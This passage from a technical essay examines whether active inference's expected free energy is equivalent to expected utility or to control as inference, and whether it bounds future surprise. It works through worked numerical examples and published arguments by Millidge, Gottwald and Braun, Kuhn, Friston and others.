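Conditioning on success also makes the agent optimistic. If the 80/20 gamble succeeded, the probability that it gave A is 0.64/0.68, or 94 per cent. A plan based on that figure relies on luck that the agent cannot control. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual remedy, requiring the agent's predicted states to follow the model's own dynamics. Each plan's score is then its expected log probability of success. In the main example, A scores −0.223 and the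 gamble scores −0.500, the same as their expected log preferences.

So writing goals as probabilities does not by itself change the ranking of gambles. Millidge and colleagues argue that control as inference and active inference differ mainly in where the goals enter the model. Control as inference leaves the agent's model of the world unchanged and puts the goals in the likelihood of the extra variable. Active inference has no extra variable and replaces the agent's prior over observations with the preference distribution, so the model predicts that the agent's preferences will be fulfilled.

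To isolate the effect of this difference, Millidge and colleagues construct a variant of active inference that puts the bias in the likelihood of observations, P̃(o | s). This removes the information gain and makes the objective identical to that of control as inference with fully observed states. The entropy of predicted outcomes thus enters the score because the goals are encoded in the prior over observations. According to Millidge and colleagues, active inference lends itself to goal-directed exploration, while control as inference explores only by randomizing its actions.

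Their version of control as inference for hidden states does depend on how the model describes chance, because it penalizes ambiguity. If the rewards attach to observations, the penalty makes the noisy form of the gamble worse by another 0.500 nats. In the main example, this only reinforces the choice of A. In other cases, it could make one of two plans rank higher even though they have identical outcome probabilities and therefore equal expected utility.

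Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, attach less importance to the contrast. They treat the binary variable as merely a generalization that lets any cost function serve as a log-likelihood. In their formulation, the agent treats a desired observation as if it were a measurement. For example, a controller's cost might be the squared distance from a target. If the state is observed with normally distributed noise, the log probability of a measurement exactly on target is also a squared distance, apart from an added constant and a scale factor. The controller can then use the same calculation to estimate the state and to choose actions. In a simulation of a linear system, their method estimated the state for 50 steps under random controls, then switched to control and reproduced the standard optimal solution. A conversion factor between cost and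 log probability, which the method also estimates, plays the role of β.

Imohiosen and colleagues conclude that their formulation is equivalent to active inference. But the equivalence does not extend to G, because the free energy in their derivation takes the desired observations as data and has no term for the entropy of predicted observations. Part of the confusion arises because the name "active inference" covers both objectives. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) presents active inference as a form of control as inference and multiplies the preferences directly into the model. Gottwald and Braun call an earlier version of this kind "direct" active inference and show that it is a special case of conditioning on success. Other contrasts between the two approaches are superficial. According to *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning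 and Neuroscience* (2021), either can infer plans or policies, and either can handle hidden states.

### Gottwald and Braun's two actions

Gottwald and Braun compare these rules, and some others, on a choice between two actions. The three possible observations have preferences of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Action 1 produces the first observation for certain, and action 2 produces the second or the third with equal probability. Action 2 leads to one of two hidden states, and an adjustable parameter determines how reliably each state produces its own observation. Varying the parameter can change the ambiguity of action 2 from zero to one bit (0.693 nats) without changing the overall probabilities of the observations.

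From these numbers we can calculate how probable each rule makes the two actions, if scores become probabilities through an exponential with β = 1:

| Rule | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a goal from P̃, then infer the action | 33% | 67% |
| Condition on success | 50% | 50% |
| Expected log preference | 54% | 46% |
| Risk alone | 37% | 63% |
| G, no ambiguity | 37% | 63% |
| G, one bit of ambiguity | 54% | 46% |

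The first rule is Jeffrey conditioning, which generalizes Bayes' rule to cases where the evidence is itself a distribution. The agent picks a goal with probability proportional to its desirability, then infers which action would explain it. Gottwald and Braun object that this rule ignores whether the agent can reach the goal. Half the time the agent aims at the third observation, which no action can guarantee. Conditioning on success instead weights the desirability of each observation by its probability under the action.

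Early versions of active inference scored actions by risk alone. Gottwald and Braun group them with Jeffrey conditioning because in both cases the agent tries to reproduce the preferred distribution, and the two rules give similar probabilities. Later versions add ambiguity to the score. Action 1 then scores better than action 2 once the ambiguity of action 2 exceeds 0.549 nats, even though the probability of each observation under each action is unchanged. When the ambiguity reaches one bit (0.693 nats), the observation carries no information about the state, and G agrees exactly with the expected log preference.

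Gottwald and Braun accept that punishing variable observations may sometimes be useful. They object on normative grounds, because they see no good reason for a planner to consider anything about an action beyond the probabilities it gives to the outcomes. Their argument is strongest for final outcomes like these. Knowing the hidden state might help the agent if it could act again, but in this example it has no further choice to make.

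### Matching as the aim

Supporters of active inference can accept all these figures but reject the standard behind the criticism. Da Costa and colleagues describe the agent's purpose as keeping itself distributed according to a target distribution. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, treats active inference as one of several theories in which agents seek variety within constraints, and he takes the preferences to represent the set points of a self-regulating organism. He adds that, on some formulations, the preference distribution is the agent's own predictive model with its actions averaged out.

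If the agent aims to match a target distribution over outcomes, a preference of 0.2 for B means that B should occur 20% of the time, and an agent that always ends up with A has missed its target. The violation of independence then looks less like an error. Someone who wants fish one day in five will value a fish dinner according to what they eat on the other days, so the value of one part of the mixture depends on the other parts. But this reading does not fit preferences that a modeller derives from rewards. A reward of 1 for A and 0 for B implies nothing about how often B should occur. The formula P̃ ∝ exp(βR) assigns B a share anyway, and that share changes with the unit of reward.

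"Share" is also ambiguous. In the fish example it means a share of time, which G does not measure. Suppose the agent with preferences of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B plans for five days, with the same preferences each day. The fixed sequence A, A, A, A, B has exactly the preferred proportions, but its G is 2.50 nats. Choosing A every day is better, at 1.12 nats, and a fresh 80/20 gamble every day has a G of 0. G compares the agent's uncertainty about each day with its preferences, so varying the outcomes in a sequence it knows in advance does not lower G.

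The rule that turns scores into choices can make an agent choose outcomes in proportion to its preferences over time, without the entropy term in G. An agent that chooses between A for certain and B for certain by sampling in proportion to exp(−G) picks A 80 per cent of the time, because exp(ln P̃) is P̃. An agent that samples in proportion to the exponential of its expected log preference, which has no entropy term, does the same.

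Da Costa and colleagues defend the entropy term on the grounds that it keeps the agent's options open. They cite evidence that people keep their options open and explore both randomly and in a directed way, but add that exploring generally brings more reward in the long run. A reward maximizer that plans far enough ahead could therefore show some of the same behaviour.

Having options, however, is different from facing an uncertain outcome. In the main example, with the chance in the hidden state, the agent might be allowed to exchange B for A after the draw. Recalculating at that point, it would get a G of 0.223 for A and 1.609 for B, so it would make the exchange. If it foresees this and scores only the final outcome, the gamble with the right to exchange is equivalent to A for certain, with a G of 0.223. The gamble without that right has a G of 0, so the agent prefers the version with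 fewer options.

Empowerment, another of the theories that Kiefer discusses, measures how much influence an agent's actions have on what it will observe. It is the entropy of the observations minus the entropy that remains once the actions are fixed, so a coin flip that the agent cannot influence adds nothing to it. The entropy in G is the entropy of outcomes under a plan that is already fixed, which is the term that empowerment subtracts.

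## Could some other utility function reproduce it?

Because G is not linear in probabilities, no utility function over outcomes A and B has an expectation that ranks gambles as negative G does. But a utility can attach to more than A and B, and the formula for G suggests what to add. With preferences on observations,

−G = E[ ln P̃(o) + ln Q(s | o, plan) − ln Q(s | plan) ]

The expression in brackets assigns a number to each pair of observation and state, and −G is the average of these numbers. Averaging over the states first leaves one number per observation:

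u(o) = ln P̃(o) + KL[ Q(s | o, plan) ‖ Q(s | plan) ]

The utility of an observation is then its log preference plus the amount by which it changes the agent's beliefs. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, similarly treats maximizing information gain as a special case of Bayesian decision theory, in which the utility of an observation is the change in belief it produces.

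An ordinary utility function would give "the barometer reads low" a single value, but its u depends on which barometer the agent consulted and on what the agent believed beforehand. A low reading from the working barometer has a u of −0.51. A high reading from it has a higher u, −0.28, because it changes the agent's belief in rain more (from 0.60 to 0.16). Either reading from the broken barometer has a u of −0.69, which is just its log preference.

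### Counting beliefs as outcomes

We can make u a proper utility function by including the agent's beliefs in the outcome. Researchers in planning already do something similar. Their standard model of a sequential decision with hidden states is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its reward r(s, a) depends on the state and the action, so the reward of acting under a belief b is an average:

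ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a)

This is linear in the belief. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, drop the linearity restriction and let ρ be a function of the belief itself. The ordinary POMDP is then the special case in which ρ has the linear form above, as *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) points out.

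Araya-López and colleagues motivate their work with a search for a hidden object. The searcher can learn where the object is without seeing it, by ruling out every other location. A reward function that depends only on the current state and action can't reward the searcher for knowing this. The modeller could include the whole history of the search in the state, but the number of states would grow enormously. They also consider the objection that information is always a means to some end, so a well-defined problem should reward that end. They reply that in surveillance and exploration, designers often separate gathering information from using it because they don't know in advance what the agent will find.

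One of their rewards is the negative entropy of the belief, which is highest when the agent is certain. This differs from information gain, which is zero when the agent is already certain. Wei proves that adding information gain makes the reward concave in the belief, and warns that it may distract an agent from its task. In general, a reward for information gain must depend on the beliefs before and after the observation. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) uses such a reward, ρ(b, a, b′), for the move from belief b to belief b′.

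The utility ln P̃(o) minus the entropy of the final belief ranks the two barometer plans as −G does, because consulting an instrument doesn't change the weather and the entropy of the earlier belief is therefore 0.67 nats for both. For gambles, the utility must also depend on the earlier belief. When outcomes are fully observed, u(o) is ln P̃(o) − ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the plan gave to the outcome. For the agent with preferences of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, getting A for certain has a utility of −0.223, while A and B both have a utility of zero in the 80/20 gamble. The agent values B from the gamble more than A for certain, although it prefers A to B when both are certain.

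This utility reproduces the agent's choices without violating independence. If a coin toss decides between A and B, replacing B with A also changes the other half of the toss, from "A after an even chance" to "A after no uncertainty". The two gambles then have no outcome in common, so the axiom doesn't apply to them.

Protecting the axiom in this way makes it less useful. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires a ranking of all gambles over the outcomes, including an impossible one that gives "A, which had a probability of 0.8" for certain. If we went further and made the plan itself part of the outcome, any ranking of plans would match a ranking by some expected utility, because we could give every outcome of a plan a utility that matches the plan's place in the ranking.

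Belief-dependent rewards are almost as permissive. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* allows rewards for minimizing information, for example to protect privacy. So knowing that an agent maximizes some expected belief-dependent utility tells us very little about what it will do. G is much more specific, because the model and P̃ determine it completely. If an agent with flat preferences turned down a free informative reading, it would not be minimizing G. But we can predict this from the formula for G without knowing that a utility representation exists.

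### The complete class theorem

Some proponents of active inference argue in the other direction, that prior beliefs can replace any reward or cost function. They often cite the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s.

The theorem concerns an agent that sees some data and chooses an action without knowing the state of the world. A loss function specifies how bad each action is in each state, and a decision rule specifies an action for each possible observation. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. If there are finitely many states and the agent may randomize between rules, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior over the states, meaning that it minimizes expected loss under that prior. If the achievable losses are also bounded below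 and form a closed set, any rule that isn't optimal for any prior is dominated by one that is optimal for some prior. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible rules are only limits of rules that are optimal for a prior.

The theorem keeps the loss function fixed and supplies a prior about the world to go with it, so it does not turn losses into priors.

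Henriksen (2020), in *Variational Free Energy and Economics Optimizing With Biases and Bounded Rationality*, uses the theorem to equate subjective utility with prior preferences. He omits the admissibility condition and so claims that any observed choice is optimal under some prior. This is false if the losses are fixed. Suppose the walker also owns a leaky umbrella, which gives a utility of 3 in any weather, while the good one gives 5. No belief about rain makes the leaky umbrella the best choice. If the analyst can also choose the losses, the claim is true but trivial, because a constant loss makes every choice optimal under every prior. Henriksen concedes that many statements derived from the theorem are unfalsifiable, and he uses the theorem mainly to question whether economists can call behaviour irrational.

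Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, are more careful, because they include admissibility and note that different pairs of prior and cost function can produce the same decisions. Suppose one walker gives rain a probability of 0.6, gains 5 units from having the umbrella in the rain and loses 5 from carrying it when it is dry. Another gives rain a probability of 0.3 and has the same loss, but gains 17.5 units from having the umbrella in the rain. For both, the expected gain is 1.5 times the expected loss. A barometer reading changes the odds of rain by the same factor for both, so they make the same choice after any reading. But they would forecast different chances of rain, and only the first would accept an even-money bet on it.

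So we cannot distinguish the walker's beliefs from the walker's desires by the umbrella choices, but we can by other choices. Friston and colleagues propose to resolve the ambiguity by absorbing the cost function into the prior beliefs. This is a choice of notation that the theorem allows but does not require.

In the LessWrong discussion *God help us, let's try to understand Friston on free energy*, one contributor makes the stronger claim that priors and utility functions are isomorphic by the complete class theorem, provided that utility does not grow too fast. For finitely many outcomes, the exponential P̃ ∝ exp(βU) converts one into the other without the theorem. For infinitely many outcomes, limiting growth is not enough. A utility that is the same for every whole number doesn't grow at all, but no probability distribution gives all the whole numbers equal probability. The modeller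 could multiply exp(βU) by a baseline distribution that shrinks fast enough, but log preference would then differ from utility by more than a choice of unit and zero point.

### Control without a cost function

Friston and colleagues also give a construction that doesn't depend on Wald. A modeller first solves a decision problem in the usual way, using rewards to find the optimal policy. The policy implies a probability for each move from one state to the next. The modeller then gives these probabilities to the agent as prior beliefs about how the world will change. The agent infers its current state, predicts the next one and acts to bring about the observations that best fit the prediction. As a result, it takes the actions that the optimal policy prescribes.

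The construction proves that an agent can act optimally without representing a reward, but the modeller still needed rewards to calculate the beliefs. In a second version, the modeller specifies priors over only the final state and the controls, with the control priors replacing control costs. The agent infers how to reach that state. Friston and colleagues apply this version to the mountain car problem, in which a car too weak to climb straight to its parking place must first go up the opposite slope to gain momentum. They specify the goal directly as a belief about where the car will end up.

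They also argue that prior beliefs can express more than value functions can. Motion that follows the slope of a value function cannot circulate, but walking and handwriting involve rotation, which a prior over trajectories can easily describe. This limit applies to values defined only on states. Decision theory also allows rewards that depend on actions, such as r(s, a), and a reward for each clockwise step is enough to make an agent go round in circles. As with u(o), whether another utility function can reproduce the behaviour depends on what that function may take as input.

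None of this carries over to G, because the construction minimizes variational free energy and has no information gain term. Suppose there are two fully observed outcomes, A and B. An expected utility maximizer that prefers A ranks gambles by their probability of A. An agent minimizing G ranks highest the gamble whose outcome distribution matches the preference distribution P̃, so it ranks a certain A first only if P̃(A) is 1. But every other gamble then has an infinite G, and the agent can't rank a 90 per cent chance of A above a 10 per cent chance. No preference distribution therefore reproduces the whole ranking. A modeller can always reproduce a single choice by setting P̃ equal to the outcome distribution of the chosen act, which makes that act's G zero, but may need a new P̃ when the options change.

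### Can a preference be a belief?

Gershman asks why utility should follow probability. Someone born into poverty may be very likely to lack basic goods, but that doesn't make the lack desirable. The usual reply, which he also sets out, is that ancestors who spent much of their time in bad states left fewer descendants, so evolution may have given us the belief that such states are improbable.

The reply may explain where preferences come from, but the individual still has to learn from experience. After a month of rain, the walker should expect more rain but has no reason to like getting wet any better. An agent should revise a forecast that turns out wrong, but it can keep a preference however often that preference goes unmet. If the agent updated P̃ in the same way as its forecasts, living in poverty would lead it to prefer being poor.

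Active inference models avoid this by keeping the preference distribution, P̃(o), separate from the predictions, Q(o | plan). If the two were equal, the risk would be zero for every plan, G would reduce to ambiguity, and the agent would seek only unambiguous observations. So P̃ has the mathematical form of a belief but functions as a desire. Gershman suggests that active inference may be "just Bayesian decision theory in disguise", because a modeller who can choose probabilities to match utilities gets the same behaviour. He allows that the theory can make distinctive predictions if probabilities and utilities differ, or if treating planning as inference leads the brain to use different approximations.

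Friston and colleagues answer the charge of emptiness by arguing that the theory of reward is circular, because it explains behaviour by a value function and then defines value as whatever the behaviour maximizes. Prior beliefs, by contrast, can result from optimization at a slower timescale, through learning or natural selection. But evolution can also shape a reward function. Expected utility theory is also not circular when its outcomes are fixed in advance, because an agent can then violate the independence axiom, as one that minimizes G does.

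The philosopher David Spurrett points out in *What is to be done?* (2012) that an animal that expects to forage, avoid predators and reproduce still needs some way to decide where to forage and how much danger to accept for food. A preference distribution can provide this, because differences in log preference set the rate at which the animal trades one outcome for another. Utilities also set these rates, which supports Spurrett's point that reward is hard to do without.

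### Does active inference subsume expected utility?

In *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, Kuhn (2025) examines these claims from the standpoint of microeconomics. The thesis is that expected utility is a special case of active inference. Kuhn quotes the statement in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* that active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory". Kuhn thinks the thesis, if true, would have enormous consequences for economics, because much of welfare economics adds up the utilities of individual agents.

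Two of Kuhn's examples come from the active inference literature and use a T-shaped maze. One arm holds a reward of 1 and the other a punishment of −1, and a cue reveals which is which. The agent has two moves and, in the version by Sajid and colleagues, can't leave an arm once it has entered. Guessing has an expected reward of 0, while checking the cue and then taking the reward guarantees 1. An agent with an ordinary linear utility therefore checks the cue, as long as it can choose a policy that depends on what it sees.

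In the version from *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, the agent can leave the wrong arm and correct its mistake. Guessing now gives a total of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and checking the cue gives 1. An agent with linear utility is indifferent. Kuhn raises the total to a power c, a standard way to model attitudes to risk, and any positive c below 1 makes the agent prefer the cue. But this agent checks the cue to avoid a gamble, not to gain information, and its behavior in the maze alone doesn't reveal which motive it has. If we replace the cue with a guaranteed reward of 1, this agent takes the reward, while an agent that minimizes G takes the gamble because its outcomes are more spread out.

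Kuhn's example is a paraglider choosing between two mountains. The first is 1 kilometre high, and the paraglider reaches the top with probability 0.6. The second is 1.5 kilometres high, and the probability is 0.4. Failure means falling into a chasm, with a reward of 0. Both choices have an expected height of 0.6 kilometres and an outcome entropy of 0.67 nats, so an agent that minimizes G with P̃ ∝ exp(R) is indifferent between them, whereas a risk-averse utility maximizer chooses the safer first mountain.

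The disagreement becomes sharper if the second mountain is 1.2 kilometres high and its path succeeds half the time. The expected heights are still equal, but the entropy is higher for the second path, so the agent minimizing G strictly prefers it despite the greater chance of a fall. Still, the original example compares a curved utility with a linear reward. If P̃ also used the curved utility, the active inference agent would choose the safer path in Kuhn's version. Kuhn recognizes this option but doubts that utility functions specific to each agent fit the physicalist philosophy behind active inference. The formula for G does allow such functions.

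### The bridge through bounded rationality

Kuhn then tries to derive active inference from expected utility by making deliberation costly. In information-theoretic bounded rationality, an agent starts from a default distribution P₀ and pays for each nat by which it departs from it. It maximizes

F = E[ U ] − (1/β) KL[ Q ‖ P₀ ]

As β goes to infinity, the penalty on deliberation vanishes and only the expected utility remains. Gottwald and Braun list many uses of such trade-offs in economics, including models of people whose choices vary because their resources are limited.

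The distribution that maximizes F is P* = P₀ exp(βU) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for U and substituting it back gives

F = (1/β) ( ln Z − KL[ Q ‖ P* ] )

Kuhn treats P* as the preference distribution and ln Z as a constant. Maximizing F is then equivalent to minimizing the divergence from P*, which equals G when states are fully observed. Kuhn concludes that the two theories agree in this case.

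The agreement depends on the default distribution. In Kuhn's derivation, P₀ is the distribution of states that follows from an action, so P* and Z should differ between actions. Kuhn removes this difference by assuming that preferences don't depend on the action. Without that assumption, an agent free to choose Q reaches a divergence of zero for every action, and ln Z alone ranks the actions. With log preference as utility and β = 1, Z is the success probability from control as inference, so this version of bounded rationality satisfies independence. Its agent prefers a certain A to the 80/20 gamble, whereas an agent that uses G prefers the gamble when its outcomes are fully observed.

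The equivalence holds if P₀ is the same uniform distribution for every action and Q is the distribution of outcomes the action produces. F is then −G/β plus a constant. But the agent is then penalized for making outcomes more predictable than a uniform distribution, and that penalty is hard to interpret as the effort of thinking.

Kuhn finds that when states are hidden, the bounded agent minimizes G minus the ambiguity, and describes the resulting behaviour as slightly different. For the barometers, the difference reverses the choice. When preferences are over observations and the second factor is the agent's posterior, G minus the ambiguity equals the risk. The risk is slightly lower for the broken barometer, so the bounded agent consults that one.

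Expected utility theory can therefore exactly redescribe an agent that minimizes G, but only if utility depends on the agent's beliefs before and after each observation. The axioms then rule out very little. Active inference can redescribe an expected utility maximizer's choice from any one set of fully observed options, but may need a new preference distribution for the next set. With P̃ ∝ exp(βU) held fixed at a finite β, active inference does not contain expected utility as a special case.

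## Is it a variational bound on surprise?

Proponents of active inference derive G from the free energy principle, the wider theory behind active inference, which holds that any organism that maintains itself behaves as if it kept the surprise of its observations low. The organism does this by minimizing variational free energy, an upper bound on that surprise. If G is the same kind of bound for future observations, then planning by G extends the minimization of surprise to those observations, and the information gain follows from the theory without a separate assumption.

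The answer also determines how G relates to expected utility. A planning agent measures the surprise of an observation under its preference distribution, as −ln P̃(o). Averaging over the observations that a plan would produce gives

expected surprise = −E[ ln P̃(o) ]

This is expected utility with its sign reversed, if log preference is the utility. (Surprise in this sense has little to do with forecasting. A walker who is certain to get wet, and dislikes it, faces a high expected surprise.)

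### The consistency argument

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues set out the usual argument for G, a reductio ad absurdum. An agent's prior beliefs about which plan it will follow drive its choices. By the free energy principle, everything in the agent that can change, including whatever determines its plans, changes so as to minimize free energy. Suppose the agent did not believe that it would choose plans with low free energy in the future. It would then choose other plans and so would not minimize free energy, which contradicts the principle. The only consistent prior is therefore that the agent will minimize its future free energy. Since it has not yet seen the future observations, it has to average over them.

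Even if we grant every step, it follows only that the agent minimizes "the free energy of the future", which still has to be defined. G does not appear in the argument. Millidge and colleagues point out that the literature takes G to be the natural candidate without showing that it is the only one.

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) still includes among the theory's basic premises the idea that an agent minimizes a single quantity, variational free energy, in everything from perception to action. But the agents in that paper minimize variational free energy to perceive and learn, and score their plans by expected free energy. This fits the premise only if expected free energy is a version of variational free energy.

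### A free energy of the future

Millidge and colleagues propose two requirements for any quantity that extends variational free energy to future observations:

- It must be a divergence between the agent's posterior beliefs and its generative model, so that minimizing it brings those beliefs closer to the correct posterior.
- It must be an upper bound on expected surprise, because surprise is what the free energy principle says organisms keep low.

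To meet them, they keep the terms of the ordinary formula, make the beliefs depend on the plan, and average over the observations that the agent predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future, or FEF:

FEF(plan) = E[ ln Q(s | o, plan) − ln P̃(o, s) ]

They note that Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković had proposed an equivalent quantity in 2018, the "predicted free energy".

The definition of G differs from the FEF in only one term, having ln Q(s | plan) where the FEF has ln Q(s | o, plan). G therefore uses the agent's belief about s before the observation, whereas the FEF, like variational free energy, uses the belief the agent would hold afterwards.

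In the earlier barometer example, a low reading that the agent has already seen has a surprise of 0.48 nats, which equals the variational free energy of the updated belief. If we put the old belief inside the logarithm but still average over the updated one, as the formula for G does, the result is 0.30 nats. This is less than the surprise, so the quantity can't be an upper bound on surprise. Millidge and colleagues make the general point that G does not become variational free energy once the observation is known, so an agent that plans by G needs a separate objective for perception.

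### The upper bound and the lower bound

The proof that the FEF is an upper bound repeats the standard proof for variational free energy. The surprise of a single observation is the negative logarithm of a sum over hidden states:

−ln P̃(o) = −ln Σ P̃(o, s)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(s | o, plan) turns the sum into an average over the agent's posterior:

−ln P̃(o) = −ln Σ Q(s | o, plan) [ P̃(o, s) / Q(s | o, plan) ]

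By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. With the minus sign, this becomes

−ln P̃(o) ≤ Σ Q(s | o, plan) ln [ Q(s | o, plan) / P̃(o, s) ]

Averaging both sides over the predicted observations gives the expected surprise on the left and the FEF on the right. They differ by the expected divergence of the agent's posterior from the preference model's posterior. The agent can shrink this gap by improving its inference, just as it can with data it already has.

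For G, Millidge and colleagues use the decomposition into log preference and information gain:

G = expected surprise − information gain

Information gain is an average of divergences, so it is never negative. When inference is accurate, G is therefore a lower bound on expected surprise. Subtracting the definition of G from that of the FEF also gives an identity that holds for any preference model, as long as both use the same one:

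G = FEF − information gain

Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information gain in G does not come from variational inference. It is there by construction.

The agent with preferences of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B can either have A for certain or take a gamble that gives A with probability 0.8. In the gamble, chance selects a state, which the agent then observes.

| | A for certain | Gamble |
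|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.500 |
| FEF | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| G | 0.223 | 0 |

The agent that minimizes G takes the gamble, which has more than twice the expected surprise of the alternative. A low G would guarantee low expected surprise if G were an upper bound, but it is a lower bound. Here, a G of 0 shows only that the expected surprise is at least 0, which is true of every plan with discrete outcomes. Millidge and colleagues describe the bound as the wrong way around. To bring G closer to expected surprise, the agent would have to avoid information, but minimizing G makes the agent seek information.

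### When G is above expected surprise

Millidge and colleagues allow for an exception. If the agent's posterior is inaccurate, their decomposition of G has another positive term, the posterior error:

G = expected surprise + posterior error − information gain

G is above expected surprise whenever the error is larger than the information gain. They expect this to be rare, because inference reduces the error and agents that minimize G look for more information. It could happen before the agent's beliefs have settled.

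Suppose an agent with flat preferences consults the working barometer but never updates on the reading. Its information gain is zero, its average posterior error is 0.33 nats, and its G is 1.03, above the expected surprise of 0.69. This result depends on averaging over the agent's faulty posterior. If we instead average over the states and readings that the model predicts, and use the exact posterior in the preference model, G no longer depends on the faulty posterior and is 0.42, again below expected surprise. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* treats the two averages as equal, which is true only if the posterior is exact.

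Preferences over states provide another exception, even when inference is exact. The term that counted as posterior error becomes the expected evidence bound. For the traveller at the contaminated well, this term is 4.51 nats and the information gain is zero, so the G of filling the cup is far above the expected surprise. Whether G is above or below expected surprise therefore depends partly on how the modeller writes the preferences.

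### Does the FEF discourage exploration?

The best-known claim in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* is that the natural extension of variational free energy penalizes exploration. To show this, Millidge and colleagues factor the preference model as P̃(o | s) Q(s | plan), which puts the goals into the likelihood. Substituting this into the FEF gives

FEF = −E[ ln P̃(o | s) ] + information gain

The information gain now has a plus sign, so an agent that minimizes the FEF pursues its goals while learning as little as possible. The term has the same sign in ordinary variational free energy, where it is usually called complexity and keeps the posterior close to the prior unless the data justify a change.

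But their formula for G, in the same comparison, uses another preference model, P̃(o) Q(s | o, plan). The following argument does not come from the literature, apart from one step. Put this second preference model into the FEF as well:

FEF = E[ ln Q(s | o, plan) − ln P̃(o) − ln Q(s | o, plan) ]

If inference is exact, the two posterior terms are the same and cancel:

FEF = −E[ ln P̃(o) ]

Millidge and colleagues themselves note in an appendix that the FEF reduces to the expected surprise when the true and approximate posteriors are equal. They don't mention that the penalty on exploration then disappears. With the same preference model as G and exact inference, the FEF is negative expected utility.

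Conversely, as in the comparison with control as inference, G loses its information gain when the goals are in the likelihood, and reduces to −E[ ln P̃(o | s) ]. Each preference model therefore makes one of the two quantities neutral about information. The barometers, with equal preferences for both readings, show all four combinations. (For the goals in the likelihood, each reading has a preference of 0.5 in either state.)

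| Quantity | Preference model | Working barometer | Broken barometer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | P̃(o) Q(s given o) | 0.424 | 0.693 | Working |
| FEF | P̃(o) Q(s given o) | 0.693 | 0.693 | Indifferent |
| G | P̃(o given s) Q(s) | 0.693 | 0.693 | Indifferent |
| FEF | P̃(o given s) Q(s) | 0.962 | 0.693 | Broken |

The first row describes an agent that seeks information and the last row one that avoids it, but the two rows differ in both the quantity and the preference model. If we hold the preference model fixed, G still favours information more than the FEF does, by exactly the information gain, but only the combination in the last row penalizes learning.

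If the consistency argument is sound and Millidge and colleagues' two requirements are the right ones, an agent with accurate inference and preferences over observations should maximize expected log preference. The free energy principle would then lead to expected utility, and G would be the departure from it, reversing the usual picture of how the two theories are related.

An agent that is neutral about information for its own sake can still explore to make a better decision later, like the driver who checks the mirror before deciding whether to pull out. Millidge and colleagues score each future time step separately, so their approach can't account for this kind of exploration. They suspect that deriving the best way to explore would require a model in which time steps depend on one another and the agent learns as it goes.

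### Attempts to repair the derivation

A different proof might still show that G is an upper bound, but the most direct one, which Millidge and colleagues try in an appendix, does not. It repeats the proof for the FEF with the prior belief, Q(s | plan), in place of the posterior. Jensen's inequality still applies, and the expression being averaged is the same as in G. However, the average is over observations and states drawn independently, whereas in G they are drawn jointly.

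In the barometer example, with flat preferences and the exact posterior in the preference model, averaging as if the reading and the weather were independent gives 1.03 nats. Averaging over their joint distribution gives G, which is 0.42 nats. The expected surprise is 0.69 nats, so the proof's upper bound on surprise is the first average, not G.

The gap would close under either of two assumptions. Observations and states could be independent, which would make it pointless to infer one from the other, or the prior could equal the posterior, which would mean the agent learns nothing. Either assumption makes the information gain zero, so the proof would work only when the term it was meant to justify is absent from G.

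Millidge and colleagues find the second assumption in a proof from Thomas Parr's 2019 doctoral thesis. It starts from the fact that the divergence between the predicted and preferred joint distributions can't be negative. Rearranging this gives

FEF ≥ H[ Q(o | plan) ]

which is correct, though it bounds the entropy of the predicted observations and not their surprise under the agent's preferences. Parr then replaces the posterior with the prior to get G on the left-hand side. The A/B gamble is a counterexample to the result, since its G is 0 and the entropy of its outcomes is 0.500. Millidge and colleagues accept that the replacement might be defensible in continuous time, once inference has reached an equilibrium. In discrete time, they argue, the agent's prior at each step is its previous posterior carried forward through the dynamics, and a new observation will generally change it.

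### Friston's upper bound

Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, claims that expected free energy is an upper bound on future surprise. His argument starts from physics rather than from an agent with goals. He considers any system with a boundary, called a Markov blanket, that statistically separates its internal states from external states. The boundary consists of sensory states, which the internal states do not influence, and active states, which the external states do not influence. Friston calls the internal and active states together "autonomous".

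He also assumes that the system converges to a nonequilibrium steady state, meaning that the probability distribution over its states eventually stops changing, even though energy keeps flowing through the system. This steady-state distribution serves as the preference distribution, so the states that the system typically occupies count as the ones it prefers.

The proof has three steps:

1. Once the system has converged, its predicted distribution over all states equals the steady-state distribution, so the divergence between them is zero.
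2. Writing out this divergence shows that expected free energy then equals the surprise of the system's own states, given where the system started.
3. Averaging over the sensory states gives an upper bound on the surprise of the autonomous states alone.

The third step holds for discrete states because the difference between the two sides is the entropy of the sensory states given the autonomous ones, which can't be negative. With continuous states, the inequality would need a further condition because entropy can be negative. For example, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an entropy of −0.88 nats.

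Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) restate the bound more simply in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*. Because the divergence is never negative, expected free energy is at least as large as the average surprise of the system's states as the system approaches its steady state, where the two become equal.

This proof and the one in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* concern different formulas, so their results only seem to contradict each other. Friston defines expected free energy by subtracting the entropy of the external states given the system's own states, which include its sensory states. This is the entropy of a belief after the observation, so his quantity has the form of the FEF.

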